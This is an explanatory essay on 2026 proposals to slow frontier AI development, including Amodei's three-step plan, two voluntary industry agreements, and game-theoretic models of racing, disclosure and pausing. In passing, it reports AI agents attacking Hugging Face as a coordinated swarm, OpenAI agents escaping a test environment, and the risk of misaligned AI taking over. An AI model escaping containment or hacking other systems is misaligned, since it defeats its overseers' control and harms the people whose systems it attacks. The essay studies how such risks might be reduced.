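In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of AI companies later asked the US government to support an international framework for slowing development. According to Axios, the signatories acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the petition's wording.

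Amodei's essay followed on September 12. He wrote that he had changed his mind about slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

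His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Next, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the governments of those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

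The other leaders' support was quick but varied in substance.

- Altman agreed on the need to pace and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI.
- Hassabis said that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work. He had proposed an industry standards body in July, which would test models before release.
- Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, adds that Musk had earlier suggested letting competitors examine one another's models before release. This would meet the main condition for a credible warning, since rivals could check the danger for themselves.

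Only Altman's promise about evaluators was a specific new commitment, and it didn't require OpenAI to slow down. It fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this can happen through recruitment. Anthropic asks people who join because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in it. Most of the race models leave out this pressure. It may work well for practices that barely slow a company down, but Altman's quick agreement doesn't show that rivals would copy a slowdown that put them at a disadvantage.

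By November, Amodei was calling for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", which is hard to reconcile with his January statement. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer matters for the choice of model, because if Amodei thinks that even a universal pause would be worse than careful development, better monitoring could help his company pace its development but would not persuade it to stop.

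### China and the incumbents

The Trump administration objected mainly because of China. "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said. Trump also rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports that the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

Amodei wants to slow down without letting China overtake the United States. To that end, he supports measures such as restricting exports of advanced chips and strengthening protection against the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger lead would make American restraint easier. But it could make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, a laggard accepts restraint because the leader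 keeps sharing technology with it, whereas Amodei's plan would ask China for restraint while withholding the technology.

The AI Futures Project instead proposes a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, says in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers a model learns in training. In Gan's model, publishing all capability findings removes the reason to race. Publishing that much would also erode the lead that Amodei wants to protect, so the two plans depend on opposite views of what makes slowing down possible.

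Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Anthropic's chief executive should not decide how fast everyone else may go, because Anthropic is winning the race. Fudenberg and Koh cite similar warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

A company can profit from a rule that also makes the world safer. In Gan's model, a common speed limit raises the expected payoff of every laboratory, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the limit would fail. But the model omits newcomers, whom a limit could shut out, and assumes that no laboratory starts ahead, so it doesn't address Karpf's complaint about a leader writing the rules. Amodei's answer is legislation, because he doesn't think anyone should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves fully.

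The industry's lobbying has been less consistent. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. The prisoner's dilemma suggests that a company should want a rule that binds everyone. A company that did want one would have little reason to oppose mandatory audits unless it disliked the details of the proposals or cared more about its own freedom.

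### Two agreements without a speed limit

The campaign led to two voluntary agreements. The details of the Paris Call in the table come from The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

| | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 29, 2026 | November 9, 2026 |
| Companies | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
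| Governments | United States | Six, including France and Canada |
| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator for each company | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Alerts about incidents | None | Shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Speed limit | None | None |

Under the accord, each company adds an internal team and an independent board committee to its ordinary controls and outside auditor. The controls should also prevent models from hacking other systems, a problem the summer's incidents had exposed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

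Neither agreement covers all the main competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call.

The alerts in the Paris Call are the part of either agreement that most resembles the warnings between rivals described in the theory. They could help if the companies send enough evidence for others to check. But the signatories set no deadlines, and an alert that arrives months after an incident may be too late to affect the next training run.

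### Would the accord slow the race?

Gan concludes that it would not, because the accord lets each laboratory choose how much computing power to spend on capability research. Each laboratory therefore still gains as much from arriving early as before. A separate voluntary pledge to go slower would not last either, because each laboratory could gain by breaking it.

Audits might still lead laboratories to devote more computing power to safety. Gan tests the effect by raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The model's formulas imply that the risk of disaster would fall from 75 to about 46 percent if the laboratories kept the same pace. In the model, they instead raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

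The response to the audits is probably too strong, because allocating 25 percent to safety and 75 percent to research leaves nothing for customers. No company that sells access to its models could do this for long. A smaller response would make the accord more useful than it appears from Gan's figures, but it still wouldn't give anyone a reason to slow down.

In Gan's model, each laboratory also chooses one research share and keeps to it, so it can't make slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same. Laboratories can do this in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where an outside auditor could help by quickly revealing secret racing. The accord doesn't provide this help, because auditors report to the company's own board and nobody has to tell its rivals. Making the existing four layers compulsory would not address this problem, but requiring auditors to report capability levels to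 the other signatories would, even without a speed limit.

### Has anyone slowed down?

The clearest case is OpenAI's pause after the July break-ins. Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, which Axios describes as a pause in parts of its frontier development. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, but it could have trained the model before the break-ins, so the release date doesn't show how long the pause lasted.

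OpenAI's pause was reversible, so it fits models of pausing better than Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping. It also suggests that visible evidence of danger can change what a developer does. But after its agents escaped, OpenAI needed to repair its test environment whatever its rivals were doing, so the pause doesn't show that it would slow down to reduce a danger created by the whole industry, or that its rivals would follow.

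Anthropic has restrained its releases more than its research. It limited access to Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed over a year, but the estimate mostly covers the time before the autumn's promises, so it can't show whether the promises had any effect.

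Limiting releases may also be what other companies have in mind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, after endorsing Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't prevent another escape from a test environment, and it would widen the gap between what a developer has built and what its rivals can see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer delay before rivals see a developer's progress makes secret racing more tempting.

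## Which kind of model suits which part of the problem?

OpenAI's response to the July break-ins involved learning about a danger, disclosing it and pausing. Each of these steps appears in at least one model of an AI race, but few models include all three. The table applies the same six tests to each kind of model.

| Kind of model | Do developers choose what to disclose? | Do they choose whether to halt? | Do capabilities persist? | Is the hazard shared? | Do they learn how great the danger is? | Can new rivals enter? |
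|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static contests with private information | No | Rarely | No | Yes | No | No |
| Disclosure and signalling games | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes | No |
| Stopping games | No | Yes, for good | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dynamic games with changing capabilities | Sometimes | Yes, reversibly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evolutionary models | No | No | Within one race | In some versions | No | No |
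| Calibrated simulations | No | They choose a speed once | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The static contests include Armstrong and colleagues' model and later versions of it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), for example, solves one version for unknown, private and public capabilities. In these models, the modeller decides who knows what. Only Roussel and colleagues' contest allows halting, by giving each state the option of a moratorium. Several papers compare races with different numbers of competitors, but none of these models lets a rival enter partway through.

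Developers in Gan's model and in Stafford and colleagues' model learn how to make AI safer, but they don't learn about the danger, because they know from the start how dangerous AI is at each level of safety knowledge. No test result can surprise them. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping game comes slightly closer to including this kind of learning. Disaster behaves as if it lay at an unknown level of technology, and each day of survival shows that the firms haven't reached that level yet. But both firms see this, so neither has anything to disclose.

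### Does any model combine disclosure, halting and learning?

None of the models compared here does, although there is a model for each pair.

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader chooses how many discoveries to share, the laggard chooses whether to do research, and the probability of an accident is fixed and known. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, laboratories receive private evidence of danger and choose whether to disclose it and whether to undertake a costly safety project, but they cannot choose to halt.

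*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) combines halting and learning, though it isn't about AI. Two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one that may be good or bad. Each sees what the other chose but not how it turned out, so a player can learn from seeing the other give up on the risky option. Players can't prove their results, and a bad risky option harms only the player who tries it.

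Uncertainty about the danger would also change the mathematics of a stopping game. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard never falls as technology advances. If the hazard is instead equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 a year, its average is 0.55. If the firms race for a year and survive, the probability of the higher value falls to 29 percent and the average falls to 0.36. For a firm whose rival has stopped and whose own profits would grow at a rate of 0.5 if it continued, advancing a little further is not worth the risk at the start, when the average hazard is above 0.5, but is worth it a year later. Because survival makes the firm more willing to continue, there may no longer be a point beyond which both firms are sure to stop.

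### Matching the model to the question

Static contests suit decisions that developers make once, with no time to respond to each other, such as how careful to be just before a decisive deployment. They also suit a government's choice of a disclosure rule in advance. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* shows that in the original contest, a developer's average payoff is the average level of safety multiplied by a factor that depends only on enmity and the number of developers. Developers who didn't yet know their own capabilities would therefore all prefer whichever rule is safer. With two developers, e = 1 and µ = 2, each developer's expected payoff is 0.33 if capabilities are private and 0.29 if they are public.

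A disclosure game is the best fit for studying whether a rival will believe a warning, or what it will infer from silence. Most of these games end soon after the disclosure, so they can't show whether a halt would last. A stopping game can show this if the halt is hard to undo, and it also shows how quickly monitors need to report. Dynamic games are better for competitors who deal with each other over years and can respond to a broken promise by racing again.

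Evolutionary models suit large groups of developers that copy one another, such as hundreds of companies deciding whether to keep a routine safety practice. They suit a few leading laboratories less well. Stafford and Trager object that such models replace strategic choice with a kind of natural selection. In the model of Han and colleagues, players also cannot control monitoring. Unsafe work is discovered with a fixed probability in each round, and the developer then earns nothing for that round.

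Calibrated simulations let researchers compare policies on the same scale and see which inputs matter most. When Gan halves the effect of a head start on who wins the prize, the risk of disaster in a race falls from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling the effect raises the risk to 81 percent. Simulations are less useful for measuring how much each cause contributes to the risk. Competition for the prize accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39 percent if Gan first makes developers count all the hazard they create. The figures differ because the two causes reinforce each other, so neither is the true share.

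### Assumptions that change the answer

In the two-developer payoff table, a disaster leaves both developers with nothing. If p is 0.9 and its rival is racing, a developer expects 5 from racing and 1 from halting, so it races. If a disaster instead hit only the developer that caused it, the developer would expect 10 from halting and still 5 from racing, so it would halt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends private liability for this reason.

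The effect of a shared setback depends on how much the safe developer still has to lose. Han and colleagues report that their results for short races hold whether the setback is private or shared. This is probably because a safe developer that loses a short race earns almost nothing, so a shared setback can barely reduce its earnings.

If danger comes from having advanced systems as well as from advancing further, delay also adds risk. In Gan's original 18-month race, another month of delay lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 because safety researchers learn more, but raises it by about 0.026 because dangerous systems are in use for longer. If the same 75 percent risk were concentrated in nine months, the reduction would hardly change, but the increase would be 0.064. The net reduction from a month of delay would then be only a little more than half as large.

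The effect of adding rivals depends on a similar modeling choice. In Gan's main calculation, where extra laboratories don't add to the hazard at a given speed, a fourth laboratory makes each one race harder. If each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, the hurdle for a month of delay falls from 8.3 to about 8.0 percent, so each races slightly less hard. Total risk still rises because there are more laboratories.

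**Whether a halt is reversible.** In the contest example from the stopping game, both firms would be better off stopping at a technology level of 1.0 than at 3.5, but a firm that stops permanently at 1.0 can't respond if its rival continues. If halts are reversible and each firm sees the other's moves immediately, each can threaten to resume as soon as the other does. If a breach led both to continue to 3.5, each would get 7.3 instead of 10.5, so both could stay at 1.0 as long as they believed each other's threats. However, reversibility also means that 3.5 is no longer a firm upper limit.

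When p is above 0.5, the payoff table is a stag hunt with two equilibria, and the predicted risk depends on which one the modeller reports. A modeller who reports the safer one will predict no disaster. One who assumes that developers start out evenly divided and copy whoever earns more will predict racing whenever p is below two thirds. At p = 0.6, the first modeller predicts a risk of zero and the second predicts a risk of 60 percent, from the same payoffs.

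Stafford and colleagues choose the equilibrium with the lowest risk, so their results describe the best case. They find that the safest and most dangerous equilibria differ most when the temptation to trade safety for performance is moderate, because each player then holds back only if it expects the other to.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the same pair of plans can allow more than one path. Suppose two firms start below the safety threshold and plan to race everywhere except exactly on it, where they will pace. When they reach the threshold, they could follow it. They could also pass through it and keep racing, which still fits their plans because their speed at a single instant doesn't affect their capability. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm values a pair of plans by the best path those plans allow.

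### How doubt about a rival reverses the advice on transparency

In the stopping game with delayed news, the effect of faster monitoring reverses when only the firms' trust in each other changes. The table uses the same payoffs and hazard as before. A rational rival is one that stops once it learns that the other firm has stopped.

| Chance that the rival is rational | News takes 20 years on average | News takes one year on average |
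|---|---|---|
| 100% | Firms may stop at once or race forever | Firms always stop, unless disaster comes first |
| 8% | Rational firms may stop at once or race forever | Firms always race forever |

With complete trust, faster news rules out the endless race. With very little trust, it rules out the stop.

The reversal arises because a firm may want to wait for confirmation that its rival has stopped. Waiting costs the firm 5/(ω + 0.6) times its current annual profit if the rival stops today, where ω is the detection rate per year, and gains it 0.44 times that profit if the rival never stops. A firm that is certain its rival will stop never waits, because it gives the gain no weight, but if it has any doubt, waiting becomes worthwhile once detection is fast enough.

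How fast news must arrive for waiting to be worthwhile depends on how much developers doubt each other. At 99 percent trust, waiting is worthwhile only if news arrives within about eight hours on average, and with news that fast, a firm would be willing to stop first anyway. Faster monitoring is therefore still good advice for developers that mostly trust each other.

### A minimal combined model

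A model can combine disclosure, halting and learning with only two developers and two levels of danger. The danger is high with probability q and otherwise low, and neither developer knows which. Both know their starting capabilities. Each month has five steps.

1. A developer that advanced in the previous month tests its newest system. If the danger is high, the test gives an alarm with probability a. If the danger is low, it never does. Only that developer sees the result.
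2. A developer that has had an alarm decides whether to prove it to its rival. The proof is convincing, but it leaks know-how that raises the rival's capability by k.
3. Both developers choose a speed at the same time, either 0 (pause) or 1 (race).
4. If either developer races, disaster strikes with a probability that depends on whether the danger is high or low. A disaster ends both developers' profits.
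5. Each developer learns what speed its rival chose L months ago.

Until a disaster, developer i earns

exp(αA − βA′)

each month, where A is its own capability L months ago and A′ is its rival's. It discounts each later month by a factor δ, and payoffs are finite if δ × exp(α) is below 1. Profits depend on past capabilities because developers could otherwise work out their rival's current speed from their own earnings.

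The leak in step 2 keeps the disclosure decision from being trivial. Without the leak, a developer would have little reason to hide an alarm, since it gains when its rival pauses. Monthly steps also matter because they prevent developers from communicating through very short pauses. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* uses separate periods partly for this reason, since players who could switch back and forth instantly could use the switches as a code without losing anything.

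After a test with no alarm, a developer's estimate that the danger is high falls from q to

q(1 − a)/[q(1 − a) + 1 − q].

If q is 0.5 and a is 0.2, it falls to 0.44, and surviving the month lowers it further. A rival that sees no proof has to consider that there may have been no alarm or that the developer may be hiding one.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is the suitable solution concept. It extends subgame perfection to games with private information, and it requires each developer to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the other's plan makes that possible. A modeller could first look for plans that depend only on beliefs and known capabilities, then allow threats to resume racing after a breach. There will probably be several equilibria, so the modeller should report at least the safest and the most dangerous.

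For each, the modeller should report:

- the chance of disaster within one year and within five years
- how often developers prove an alarm, and how long after the first alarm both have paused
- how often they pause when the danger is low
- each developer's expected payoff
- how all of these change when L falls by a month.

The combination could show when a developer should prove an alarm to its rival. Suppose the danger is high and racing carries a 5 percent risk of disaster a month. A developer has an alarm and pauses. If it proves the alarm, its rival pauses immediately, but the information this leaks reduces the developer's expected payoff by 10 percent. If it stays silent, its rival keeps racing until it sees the pause L months later, infers the danger and pauses too. Ignoring the profits lost to the rival in the meantime, the developer should prove the alarm if the chance of avoiding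 disaster during the lag, 0.95^L, is below 0.9, which means a lag of three months or more.

If monitoring lags by six months, staying silent would carry a 26 percent risk of disaster, so the developer discloses proof of the alarm and the risk is zero. If the lag is one month, silence carries only a 5 percent risk, which the developer accepts. Faster monitoring makes disaster more likely in this case because it replaces a prompt warning with a slower inference. A model of only disclosure or only pacing would not show this effect.

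Two checks would help catch mistakes. If both developers know the danger and there are no alarms, the model should behave like a stopping or pacing game with monthly moves. If speeds are fixed, it should behave like an ordinary disclosure game. A modeller could then add a third developer who enters after a year, or allow a disaster to happen while both developers pause.

### What researchers could measure

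The monitoring lag is probably the easiest quantity to measure. An evaluator inside a company could record when a model finished training and when rivals learned how capable it was. METR's review of Anthropic already provides part of one such record. Evaluators with access to two companies could estimate the gap between them by giving their internal models the same tests. To express that gap in months, they would also have to account for the trailing company's computing power.

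Researchers could partly measure the alarm rate, a, by running tests on models deliberately trained to behave dangerously. This would show how well the tests catch known kinds of danger, but not unknown ones. Sales data might give rough values for α and β.

The probability of disaster and the value of winning can't be measured directly, because nobody has observed either a disaster or a final victory, and developers' behaviour doesn't reveal them either. Gan can fit the assumed speed of the race equally well with a prize that makes up half of everything the developers could earn, if a month's head start improves a developer's odds by 8 percent, or with one that makes up a quarter, if it improves them by 16 percent. Behaviour doesn't reveal trust either, since a developer may race because it expects its rival to cheat or simply because it wants to win.

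A modeller can only vary these quantities and see whether the conclusions still hold. Gan took the 25 percent risk in the milder version of the simulation from the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. In that version, competition for the prize accounts for 44 percent of the extra risk from racing, compared with 65 percent in the original, when averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed. The risk that developers impose on each other and don't take into account becomes the larger cause.
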